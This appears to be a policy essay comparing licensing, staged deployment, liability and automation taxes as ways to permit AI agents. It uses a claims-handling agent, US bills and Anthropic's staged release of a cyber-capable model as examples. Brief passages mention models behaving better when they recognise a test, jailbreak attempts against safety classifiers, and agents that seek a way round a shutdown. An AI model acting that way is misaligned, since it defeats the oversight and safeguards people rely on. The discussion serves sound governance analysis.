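# Should permission to deploy AI agents depend on demonstrated safety or on economic readiness?

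## What permission to deploy an AI agent means, and the two tests for granting it

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and taking actions with little human direction. For example, an agent can compare air fares, choose a flight and pay for it, rather than just suggest one as a chatbot would. Because agents spend money, send messages and change records on other people's behalf, governments are deciding what condition must be met before anyone may deploy them. One possible condition is evidence that the agent is safe. The other is economic readiness, which means that buyers, workers and public institutions are ready for the agent to be used.

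### Agents, models and deployment

An agent is built around a model, a program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text, code or other output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists what developers add to the model: memory, a web browser, an interface for operating a computer, and the code that connects these tools to the model so that it can plan, act and plan again. Developers call these additions "scaffolding". The strongest agents run on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

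There is no sharp line between a model with tools and an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents already in use, requires an agent to make consequential decisions without continuous user input. In practice, this means that the system can choose its own tools and can change things on a computer as well as read them. It may still turn to a person for critical decisions.

By late 2026, consumers could buy such a system. On December 2, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Businesses can buy agents too. In September, CLARA Analytics launched what it calls "an end-to-end AI workforce" for complex casualty and workers' compensation claims,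 according to Claims Journal's *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026). The phrase is the vendor's own, but it gives a fair idea of what vendors now offer.

Anyone who grants permission has to decide whether it covers the model or the agent. When OpenAI unveiled its Dots agents in September, they ran on its GPT-6 Astra model, each with its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). By November, Forlini reports, OpenAI was routing some of their tasks to cheaper models, though the product kept its name. A permit for the agent might therefore need renewal whenever the model changes. Permitting only the model would leave open which bank accounts the agent may access.

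Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, suggest regulating a third thing, the system's degree of agency, which they separate from its intelligence. They divide agency into how rigidly a system holds to its preferences, how far it proceeds without human oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. On this view, a very capable model could do sensitive work if its developer kept its agency low. Boddy and Joseph propose a way to measure and adjust these qualities inside a model but acknowledge that it still needs empirical validation.

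Deployment means putting a system to use on real tasks. It is external when customers use the system and internal when only its developer does. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often run their own systems with fewer safeguards than customers get. Some use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and internal systems may also be able to change experimental code or launch the training of new models.

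Lawmakers have not settled whether internal use counts as deployment. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the developers of the largest models, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. It separately requires large developers to send a state office confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, by default every three months. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Kwon and Casper examined, has no means of enforcement until a system leaves the company. European law is less clear. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) describes whether the law covers internal use as one of the most challenging questions about it, while Kwon and Casper think its wording on systems that a company puts into service for its "own use" suggests that it does. A ban on deployment without permission would therefore cover much more if the definition included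 internal use.

### An agent that settles insurance claims

Suppose a home insurer installs an agent to handle claims from start to finish. A customer whose freezer failed in a power cut uploads photographs and a receipt. The agent reads the policy, checks the date of the power cut, looks for signs of fraud, and then pays or refuses the claim without any employee reviewing the decision.

Insurers already let software handle many claims and leave the uncertain ones to people. Lemonade's *Form 10-K*, its annual filing for 2025, reports that the American insurer automates roughly 55% of claims and makes its fastest payments in two seconds. Its claims bot passes on to human experts any claim that it lacks authority to settle or that raises concerns. In Germany, software handled 49.7% of Allianz's pet insurance claims in 2025 without human involvement, and staff took the cases in which the system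 was uncertain, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. Allianz is more cautious with the agents it uses for spoiled food claims in Australia, the freezer case above. Its *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven specialised agents that do everything from coverage checks to fraud detection, after which a person makes the final payout decision.

Unlike all of these, the imagined agent has nobody to review its doubtful cases. It can refuse a valid claim and leave a family to pay for repairs, or pay a false claim, which costs the insurer and eventually other customers, through higher premiums. It can also repeat one mistake across thousands of claims on the night of a storm, which a team of human claims handlers would be unlikely to do.

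If the insurer bought its model from another company, this case also involves two deployments. The developer deploys the model when it sells the insurer access, and the insurer deploys the agent when the first real claim comes in. Only the insurer knows what the agent will decide and how much it may pay out, while the developer knows far more about how the model behaves.

### Rules that act before harm and rules that act after it

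A driving test is a before-harm rule because the state checks the driver before any accident, while a lawsuit over a crash is an after-harm rule. Lawyers and economists call these *ex ante* and *ex post* rules.

Before-harm rules apply to every agent, including the many that would never have hurt anyone, and whoever enforces them has to predict which agents will cause harm. After-harm rules leave harmless agents alone and rely on established facts, but the person harmed must notice the loss, prove what caused it and find a defendant with the money to pay. A customer whose claim an agent wrongly refused may not notice the loss, because they assume the refusal was correct.

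The distinction concerns when the state steps in, and a firm may take care before then. An insurer that expects to pay for wrongful refusals has a reason to test its agent thoroughly before the first claim, even if no official ever asks for the results.

Many laws mix the two kinds. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model before or at its release, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. Neither duty amounts to permission, since no official has to approve the model. The law also targets catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A claims agent's ordinary mistakes fall far below that threshold.

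### Demonstrated safety and the two kinds of economic readiness

Demonstrated safety means evidence, which someone other than the seller judges sufficient, that a system's expected harm is below a stated limit. Expected harm is the sum, over everything that might go wrong, of the probability of each event multiplied by the loss it would cause:

expected harm = p₁ × L₁ + p₂ × L₂ + …

Suppose the claims agent decides 200,000 claims a year and wrongly refuses one in 200 of them, at an average loss to the customer of $900. That makes 1,000 wrongful refusals and $900,000 of expected harm a year. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that fraudsters find a way to trick the agent into paying and take $50 million before anyone stops them. That adds $500,000, for a total of $1.4 million. A trial on a few thousand past claims would measure the harm from wrongful refusals fairly well but provide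 almost no information about the fraud risk, which makes up more than a third of the total. The fraud losses would also fall on the insurer rather than the customers whose claims were refused, so whoever sets the limit has to decide whether to count them.

Requiring an outside judge excludes much serious work. For example, Allianz compares its systems' outputs with actual claim outcomes to catch deviations early. This is evidence about safety, possibly good evidence, but it does not demonstrate safety in this sense until someone outside the company has judged it.

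Economic readiness has two meanings that are easily confused. The first is commercial readiness, which means that the agent is reliable and cheap enough for firms to gain by using it. This is the usual test today, and companies apply it to themselves when they release a product because they expect it to be profitable. Dots are a clear example. Forlini recounts that a month before their wider release, the head of ChatGPT's consumer business told Fortune that such a release would require a breakthrough in computing efficiency. OpenAI then introduced GPT-6.2 Sol, which it says costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks, and the $20 subscribers got their agents. OpenAI also credited its work with early users on reliability, which is part of the same test.

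The second meaning is social readiness, which means that workers, welfare systems and public finances can absorb the change. A company's accounts do not measure this. In *Why Incumbents Won't Catch Up*, Schreiber (2026), a co-founder of Lemonade writing for investors, offers as proof of the company's strength that its business grew by roughly 65% between 2022 and 2025 while its headcount fell. A labour ministry looking at the same figures would ask where the next generation of claims handlers will work. One insurer's headcount is a poor guide to the whole industry's, however. Claims Journal reported in September 2026 that State Farm, a much larger insurer, was adding 3,000 claims jobs in the following year.

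An agent can pass the safety test and fail the economic one, or the reverse. The table shows this with four versions of the claims agent.

| | Economically ready | Not economically ready |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety demonstrated** | Outside auditors find few wrongful refusals; the agent saves money, and the insurer has other work for its staff | The audit is just as good, but the agent costs more than the staff it replaces (a commercial failure), or every insurer in a region dismisses its claims staff in the same year (a social one) |
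| **Safety not demonstrated** | The agent is cheap, customers like the speed and few jobs are at stake, but nobody outside the insurer has checked how many valid claims it refuses | A costly prototype that nobody outside the insurer has tested |

OpenAI faced both safety and cost obstacles in the same autumn. TechSpot reported that it launched Dots less than a day after delaying a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Cost held back the wider release of Dots. In both cases, OpenAI was judging its own product.

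Researchers who estimate the economic value of agents tend to assume that both tests have been passed. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) modelled two extreme scenarios to 2045, one in which AI only assists people and one in which agents can replace them. Annual economic growth was on average 3.8 percentage points higher in the scenario with agents, with a median difference of 2.6 points. Sytsma presents these results as an upper bound because they rest on the assumptions that the agents are safe and that the transition brings no major costs.

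### Four regimes

Licensing forbids deployment until a public authority has approved the system or its developer. The applicant might submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Boddy and Joseph propose a similar requirement, with compulsory tests before release of whether an agent stays controllable under adversarial conditions.

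Under staged deployment, an agent gets permission in steps. Each step allows it to do more than the last and depends on its record in the previous one. The claims agent might start with claims for spoiled food worth less than $500, move to burst pipes if its record is good, and handle house fires only after some years. OpenAI followed a similar pattern with Dots, which went first to subscribers paying $100 a month, but the company set the steps itself.

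A liability-first regime lets anyone deploy and makes the developer or user pay for harm afterwards. The insurer could switch its agent on tomorrow, and a customer whose claim it wrongly refused could sue. Some versions add compulsory insurance. In the version Boddy and Joseph sketch, premiums would rise with the agent's degree of agency, so caution would save money from the first day.

An automation tax is a charge on replacing labour with machines, meant to slow adoption, raise revenue or both. Pacing rules limit the speed of adoption directly. Together they make up the only one of the four regimes whose test is social readiness, so an insurer would have to pay the tax even if its agent never made a mistake.

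| Regime | Who decides on the claims agent | On what evidence | When | Who bears the cost of a wrong refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | A public authority, perhaps the insurance supervisor | Test results and a safety case | Before the first claim | The customer, unless the law also gives a right to compensation |
| Staged deployment | The authority, again at each step | The agent's record at the step before | Before each widening | The same, but few customers are exposed in the early steps |
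| Liability first | The insurer; later a court | The insurer's own tests; later the facts of the case | At launch; again after harm | The customer at first, then the insurer if the customer sues, wins and can collect |
| Tax or pacing | The legislature sets the charge or limit; the insurer decides whether the agent still pays | Figures on jobs, wages and public revenue | Before and during use | The customer, unless other law helps; the tax is aimed at the cost to displaced staff |

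The last column covers only one kind of error. An authority can also turn down an agent that would have worked well, and a tax can keep one out of use. In Australia, Allianz used an agent to cut the time for handling claims under 500 Australian dollars from around seven days to less than one. If a rule blocked such an agent, each customer would wait about six days longer, and hardly anyone would think to complain. An agent's wrongful refusals of claims can also stay hidden, since customers who believe its reasons won't complain or sue.

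## The case for licensing: no deployment until safety has been shown

Supporters of licensing accept that an authority will sometimes reject a good agent. They think approving a dangerous one can be so much worse that the law should guard against that mistake first. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public and should do the same with its most powerful AI models. Cars are a weak example compared with medicines and reactors, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles and no agency approves them before sale.

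### Why the proof should come first

The argument starts from harms that nobody can undo. Suppose officials think there is a probability q that a system is dangerous. Approving a dangerous system would cost society L, and refusing a safe one would cost C. Approval is then the better choice only if

q × L < (1 − q) × C, which is the same as q < C / (C + L)

If a wrong approval and a wrong refusal do equal harm, officials should approve anything that is more likely safe than not. If a wrong approval does 99 times as much harm, they should approve only when the chance of danger is below 1%. The harm from a wrong approval is largest, relative to a wrong refusal, where nobody can reverse the decision. An insurer that discovers its claims agent has been refusing valid claims can switch it off and pay the customers, but a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained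 model, can't recall the copies.

The people harmed by an AI agent also often had no part in buying or selling it. A patient who takes a new drug bears its risks in the hope of benefiting, but a hospital that loses its records to an agent's cyberattack gains nothing from that agent. Buyers have little reason to pay extra to protect other people, so a developer that spends money on this protection may lose sales to one that doesn't.

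Another argument for licensing is that developers know more about their models than customers do. A developer has seen its model fail in training and can run tests that few customers could afford, but it also has a commercial reason to describe the results favorably. Without outside checks, a developer that never tests for a dangerous ability has nothing damaging to disclose. Under licensing, it could not deploy the model, because it would have no evidence to submit.

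When there is little evidence about an agent's safety, as is usual for a new one, the burden of proof decides whether it can be deployed. In October 2026, the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that this arguably made a dangerous release harder to stop than it already was. Under such a rule, an untested model goes on sale because nobody can prove that it is dangerous, whereas a licensing rule would keep it off the market until there was evidence that it was safe. Celeste Maloy, a Republican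 sponsor of one of the bills now before Congress, puts the licensing side's view mildly when she says developers should "show they've done their homework" before wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

I take these to be good arguments about pandemics and large cyberattacks, and much weaker ones about insurance claims.

 

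Most of the claims agent's mistakes cost a known customer a modest sum that the insurer can repay. L is therefore not much bigger than C, so the formula no longer favours refusal in cases of doubt.

### The steps of a licence

A licensing law must define which systems need a licence. American proposals tend to use the amount of computation used in training. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. It required only "very large" developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, to hire an outside verifier. Computation is easy to measure before a model is tested, but it is a rough guide to danger because developers keep getting more ability out of each operation. The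 bill let officials raise its thresholds, which would help small firms but would not catch a smaller model that had become dangerous.

The applicant then submits a safety case. For the claims agent, the main claim might be that customers will lose less than $1 million a year through wrongful refusals. Narrower claims would support it, each with its own evidence: a trial on past claims to show that wrongful refusals are rare, a payment limit that the agent cannot change, and a drill in which staff shut it down within five minutes. A developer of a frontier model would have to address larger dangers. It could try to show that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, or that it can but the safeguards around it would hold. The second is harder to show because the safeguards have to withstand people who are trying to break them.

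Outsiders then test these claims. They may be government staff, perhaps from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models, or independent verification organisations (IVOs), private auditors that the government would license. Sexton finds drawbacks in both. Government testers could more easily use classified information, but a White House that controls them could use its power over releases for political ends. Private auditors would be more independent of politicians, but the developers they audit would pay them. Whoever does the testing, a short trial reveals little about rare failures, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in use.

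The decision needs a threshold, and the choice of threshold can matter more than the test results. One option is a fixed limit on expected harm. The July FRONTIER Act gave its auditors a different benchmark, under which mitigation is acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $30 billion of benefits a year, with a yearly chance of one in 1,000 of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so the model passes the benefit test but would fail a fixed limit of $1 billion a year. If the chance is instead one in 200, the expected loss is $50 billion a year and the model fails both. Nobody can yet estimate such a probability to within a factor of five, so two honest reviewers could reach opposite decisions under the benefit test.

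A law must also settle what happens if the authority runs out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a framework that required a CAISI evaluation before release but gave CAISI no power to block a model, and let the developer go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. Such a rule restrains developers only to the extent that CAISI has enough staff to finish evaluations on time. If a missed deadline counted as refusal instead, an understaffed authority would block every model it could not evaluate in time.

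Approval would normally come with conditions. The insurer might have to keep a record of every decision, cap each payment and report serious errors. Sexton wants releases in tiers, so that people who defend critical infrastructure get a powerful model before the public does.

Because agents change so often, a licence must also specify which changes need fresh approval. If every change did, the authority would have to review edits as minor as spelling corrections, but if none did, a developer could win approval for one model and then swap in another, as OpenAI was free to do with Dots. The July FRONTIER Act gave officials 180 days to define a "substantial" modification. Alternatively, the applicant could list its planned changes, and the tests each must pass, in the original application. The US Food and Drug Administration already accepts such plans for some medical software.

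Finally, the authority needs a way to withdraw permission. Under the July bill, the Secretary of Commerce could have suspended a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would have lasted 90 days, and renewing it would have required a new finding. Withdrawal works well when a model runs on the developer's own computers, but it hardly works at all if the weights are public.

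### Licensing the model, the agent, the use or the developer

The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design, the factory that builds it, each finished aeroplane, the airline and the pilot. Legislators would probably have to license only some of the AI equivalents, at least at first, because there are far fewer inspectors for AI.

Licensing the model requires the fewest decisions, because only a handful of companies build frontier models. One review can find a danger, such as skill at designing weapons, that would otherwise reach every product built on the model. But the reviewers won't know what each buyer will connect it to. A licence for the agent also covers its tools and instructions, and a licence for the use adds the setting, since the same agent might be acceptable for handling claims about spoiled food but not claims for disability benefits. A licence for the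 developer covers how the company works rather than a particular product. It suits internal deployment, where there may be no finished product to examine, but a well-run company can still release an unsafe model.

Boddy and Joseph propose regulating a system's degree of agency through compulsory tests, limits that differ by field, and a ceiling that no system may exceed. A tester might close a claim while the agent is working on it, or cut off its access to the payment system, and see whether it stops and asks, as a low-agency system would, or looks for a way round. This approach is attractive because high agency makes many different accidents worse, so nobody has to list the accidents in advance. But it depends on a measure of agency that has not yet been validated.

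At the other extreme, an authority could authorise each deployment separately. To handle so many applications, it might use a deployment authorisation score, a single number that combines several ratings of the case. For example, it could rate five things from 0 to 4: the size of a possible loss, the number of people exposed, the agent's freedom to act alone, the weakness of the test evidence and the difficulty of undoing a mistake. An insurer could deploy its agent if the total was 8 or less. But an agent that scored 0 on the first four ratings and 4 on the last would pass easily, even if its mistakes were permanent. The authority could prevent this by also refusing any agent that scores 4 on any rating.

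Workload is a harder problem. If 10,000 firms each wanted to deploy three agents a year, and each application took 20 hours to review, the reviews would take 600,000 hours, or more than 330 full-time staff. Firms that changed their models and applied again would add to that total. Separate authorisation therefore makes most sense for a short list of dangerous uses, with a model licence to cover dangers that are present wherever the model is used.

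### From the 2025 bill to the three bills of December 2026

Proposals to license AI predate the current bills. In 2024, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published model legislation providing for permits, emergency powers and a new federal agency. *RTFB*, by thezvi, examines that legislation in detail. A bill introduced in the U.S. Congress the same year would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models.

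In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) describes it as one of several proposals that year after the Senate voted almost unanimously to remove a provision by Senator Ted Cruz. The act would have set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and barred developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part, with fines of at least $1 million a day. It did not make deployment depend on passing the tests. Even so, it went further than leading developers were asking for. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish plans for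 reducing risk before release.

By December 2026, Congress had three stronger bills to consider, none of which had become law. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. The table follows that comparison and adds some details of the July version of the FRONTIER Act from Trahan's office.

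| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who tests** | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| **Is approval required?** | Yes, before release | Testing comes first, and the Commerce Secretary may then block release | No |
| **Do safety standards bind?** | In effect, since a model needs approval | Yes, the government sets them | No binding federal standards |
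| **Power to block** | Yes, by withholding approval | Yes, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Yes; the July version required a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| **Internal deployment** | The approval rule concerns release | Tests come before internal use too | The July version let emergency orders reach internal use |
| **Stage and start** | Announced December 3, 2026 | Discussion draft; emergency orders almost at once, most measures after 18 months | Summary published November 19, 2026; the July version allowed 180 days for its main rules |

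Only the MONITOR Act is a licensing scheme in the strict sense. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls this existing practice a "de facto" licensing system with an unpublished framework. Hashim and colleagues nevertheless rate the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

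The FRONTIER Act leaves the burden of proof with the government. Sexton complained that the July version never required anyone to decide whether to block a model before it reached the public. That version also overrode state laws on the same subjects, but none of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws.

All three bills target frontier models and the companies that build them, so the home insurer could still deploy its claims agent without asking anyone. That focus fits the argument from irreversible harm reasonably well, but it also means that none of the bills would make permission to deploy an ordinary agent depend on demonstrated safety.

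### Barriers to entry

Critics of licensing have long suspected that it would protect the companies it is supposed to restrain. An application costs a large firm much the same as a small one. If it cost $20 million, that would be 0.2% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion a year and half of revenue for a start-up with $40 million. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, many critics thought the company was trying to keep competitors out of a market it led.

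The usual reply is to exempt small firms, as the July FRONTIER Act did with its spending tiers. A start-up that builds agents on someone else's approved model would not need its own licence. This answers much of the objection, but a new company that wants to train a rival frontier model would still have to pay, and such companies are the most likely to lower the price of the models that everyone else builds on. Public funding for tests would help them more than an exemption, which they would lose just as they became serious competitors.

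Anthropic's draft bill is some evidence against the suspicion that leading developers want licensing in order to keep out rivals. A developer with that aim should have asked for an expensive licence, but Anthropic circulated something weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim still reads the draft as a win for the company's business interests. Incumbents may prefer light rules for everybody, in which case their support is a poor guide to whether a licence would hurt competition.

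### Delay

Sexton, who favours compulsory vetting, concedes that developers release frontier models every few months, while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to complete a review. If a model stays near the frontier for six months, a three-month review takes up half of its most commercially valuable period. The delay also hurts customers, including security teams that want to use the model to find flaws in their own software before an attacker does.

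Evaluators inside the company, as in the SAFE AI Act, could shorten the wait by starting work before the model is finished. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. But evaluators who share an office with developers for months may come to adopt the developers' views. Supporters of licensing can also argue that some delay is an acceptable drawback when a model's mistakes are permanent. That argument is much weaker for the many models that would turn out to be harmless.

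### Free speech

US courts strongly disfavor rules that require official permission before speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state scheme for approving films in advance. It held that a film censor must prove that a film lacks constitutional protection, act within a short fixed time, and leave the final decision to a prompt court hearing. If releasing a model counts as speech, a licence that puts the burden of proof on the developer would be hard to defend in court.

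Courts have not settled whether requiring a licence to deploy AI agents would violate free-speech protections. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that export licences for encryption source code were an unlawful restraint on speech, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case and never replaced it. Two years later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban concerned what the program did. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

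The reasoning in *Corley* suggests that licensing an agent's use would be fairly safe from a First Amendment challenge. Paying claims and moving money are conduct, and the state regulates people who do them for a living. A ban on publishing model weights looks much more like the rule in *Bernstein*, yet supporters of licensing have their best argument for controlling publication, because it is the one step that nobody can reverse. The emergency orders in the July FRONTIER Act come closer to what *Freedman* requires, because they expire, a court can review them, and the Secretary has to justify them. But they do so by giving up the central feature of a licence, the requirement that the developer prove its case first.

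### Standards that nobody yet knows how to write

Licensing requires someone to define what counts as safe enough. Even Sexton writes that calling a model safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact". The July FRONTIER Act gave officials 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. For comparison, the Institute for Security and Technology points to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident four years after Congress passed it. Defining an incident that has already happened should be easier than defining an acceptable risk of a future one.

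Supporters reply that the state can set a goal and require the developer to submit a safety case showing how the system meets it, so the state doesn't need to write a detailed standard. The developer then has to do the research that the regulator can't. If nobody can make a convincing argument that a very dangerous model is safe, supporters would count refusing a license as a success.

Licensing is weakest when an applicant's safety argument is neither convincing nor obviously wrong. Without a standard, officials have to rely on judgment, so two applicants with similar evidence may get different answers depending on who reads it or who is in office. A court would struggle to say which answer was mistaken. Officials can reduce the problem by approving a deployment small enough to judge, such as one with few users or a low payment cap, and asking for better evidence before they allow more.

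## The case for staged deployment: permission that widens as the record grows

An authority that cannot judge whether an agent is safe can still give it a small amount of work and observe the results. Doctors train this way, and companies seeking driverless-car permits go through similar steps. Supporters of staged deployment want the same for AI agents because they think some failures appear only in use. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who set out international research priorities for AI safety, call for AI that may affect users' mental health to be rolled out cautiously and gradually, as in clinical trials.

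There are good reasons to expect failures of this kind. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that agents meet situations their designers did not foresee and work for long stretches between human checks, so one error can affect many later steps. People also adapt to an agent once it is in use, and Gans (2024) notes in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that laboratory tests miss this because they can pick up only the direct effects of AI. If the home insurer's agent tends to pay when a photograph shows a receipt beside an open freezer, dishonest customers will learn to send that photograph. A trial on past claims could not reveal this, because nobody who filed those claims was trying to fool the agent.

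### How the stages work

A stage limits how much an agent can do, and therefore how much damage it can cause. It can restrict who uses the agent, which tasks the agent takes on, how much money it can spend, and whether it may take irreversible actions. Syed and colleagues give particular weight to reversibility. They place health care and critical infrastructure in their top risk tier, for irreversible harm, and managing a financial account one tier lower because the losses are recoverable.

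Spending limits are useful because they cap losses even when nobody knows how likely an accident is. The claims agent, for example, faces a supposed 1% yearly chance of a $50 million fraud. If the agent can pay out only $100,000 a day, and staff would notice a fraud within ten days, the loss is at most $1 million, whether the chance is 1% or 20%.

The authority should write the conditions for leaving a stage before the stage begins, because afterwards everyone involved has an interest in calling the results good enough. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes an unusually exact design with five levels of permitted action, from small pre-approved tasks up to an agent changing its own code. The budget ceiling rises with each level. Tests measure how well an agent keeps to its constraints, resists false information and responds to ethical conflicts under pressure. The agent's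 worst result sets its level, so a high score on one test cannot make up for a failure on another.

Certificates in this scheme lose value over time. After t months, a score R counts as only

R × e^(−λt)

where λ is the rate of decay. With λ at 0.02 a month, a score of 0.90 drops below a required 0.80 after about six months, and the agent must take the tests again. Random audits can send it down a level sooner. Any change to the model cancels the certificate, which would deal with the kind of model-swapping that OpenAI was free to do with Dots. However, Baxi's scheme covers only tasks whose results a machine can check, and that rules out a lot of insurance work. A program can confirm that a payment stayed under $500, but not that a pipe burst suddenly rather than leaking for months.

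Demotion should be automatic too. If it needs a new decision, an official has to admit that the earlier promotion was a mistake, probably while the insurer's lawyers argue that one bad month is too little evidence.

### The claims agent in three stages

For the claims agent, the stages might look like this, with purely illustrative figures.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claims** | Spoiled food up to $500, in one state | Also burst pipes up to $10,000, in five states | Also house fires up to $200,000, nationwide |
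| **Payment ceiling** | $100,000 a day | $2 million a day | $10 million a day |
| **Human role** | Staff review a refusal within two days if the customer asks | Staff also confirm refusals of claims above $5,000 | Staff also confirm every refusal of a fire claim |
| **Condition for moving up** | Six months, with no more than eight wrongful refusals in a random sample of 3,000 claims | Two years under the same error limit, including a storm that brings 1,000 claims in a week | None; permission lapses after two years unless the authority renews it |
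| **Trigger for automatic return** | Six wrongful refusals in a monthly sample of 500, or one fault that affects over 100 claims: staff take over | The same: back to stage 1 | The same: back to stage 2 |

Reviewers from outside the insurer would decide each sampled claim without seeing the agent's answer. Counting complaints instead would miss too many wrongful refusals.

The limit of eight comes from a target of one wrongful refusal per 200 claims. An agent exactly at that rate would average 15 wrongful refusals in a sample of 3,000 claims, and would pass, with eight or fewer, only about 4% of the time. An agent with a true rate of one in 500 would pass about 85% of the time and otherwise be held back for another round.

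The monthly check is cruder but quicker. If a change to the model raised the rate of wrongful refusals to one in 50, a sample of 500 would contain at least six about 93% of the time, and the agent would probably lose its wider permission within a month.

A good record at one stage may be weak evidence of how an agent will perform at the next. An agent that judges receipts for spoiled food well may be very bad at assessing house fire claims, where it has to estimate rebuilding costs and consider arson. It would also need to pass a trial on past fire claims before it handled a new one.

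### Project Glasswing

Anthropic carried out a staged release in 2026, although no law required it. On April 7 it announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

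Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the first stage. Eleven named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could use Mythos Preview for defensive work. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits and promised a public report within 90 days. It did not plan to make the model generally available. It would release other models of that class to the public only once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs, and it would first refine those safeguards on a less risky model.

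On June 2 Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also wrote there that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which it had not yet developed and knew of no other company that had.

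A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Access had widened from a handful of organisations to the general public in less than three months, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the upgrade that went to Glasswing partners, but it has a full set of classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic reported that this happened in under 5% of sessions. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, outside bug hunters had found no universal jailbreak, a general method for getting round the safeguards, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

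It is hard to see how safeguards that were missing on June 2 could be strong enough by June 9. Anthropic may have settled for less precision. In the earlier post it said the challenge was to make safeguards both strong and precise, and at the release it admitted that Fable 5's safeguards would catch some harmless requests. But its public condition for release included no figure that the safeguards had to reach, so outsiders had no fixed standard to check them against.

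The restricted stage also produced the wrong kind of evidence for this decision. Glasswing's partners were defenders with strong reasons not to misuse the model, so their record showed how useful it was but almost nothing about what criminals would do with it. Evidence about that came from bug hunters and other testers, whom Anthropic could have hired without having any partners. The stage did give defenders time to fix flaws before similar models spread, which may have been its main benefit.

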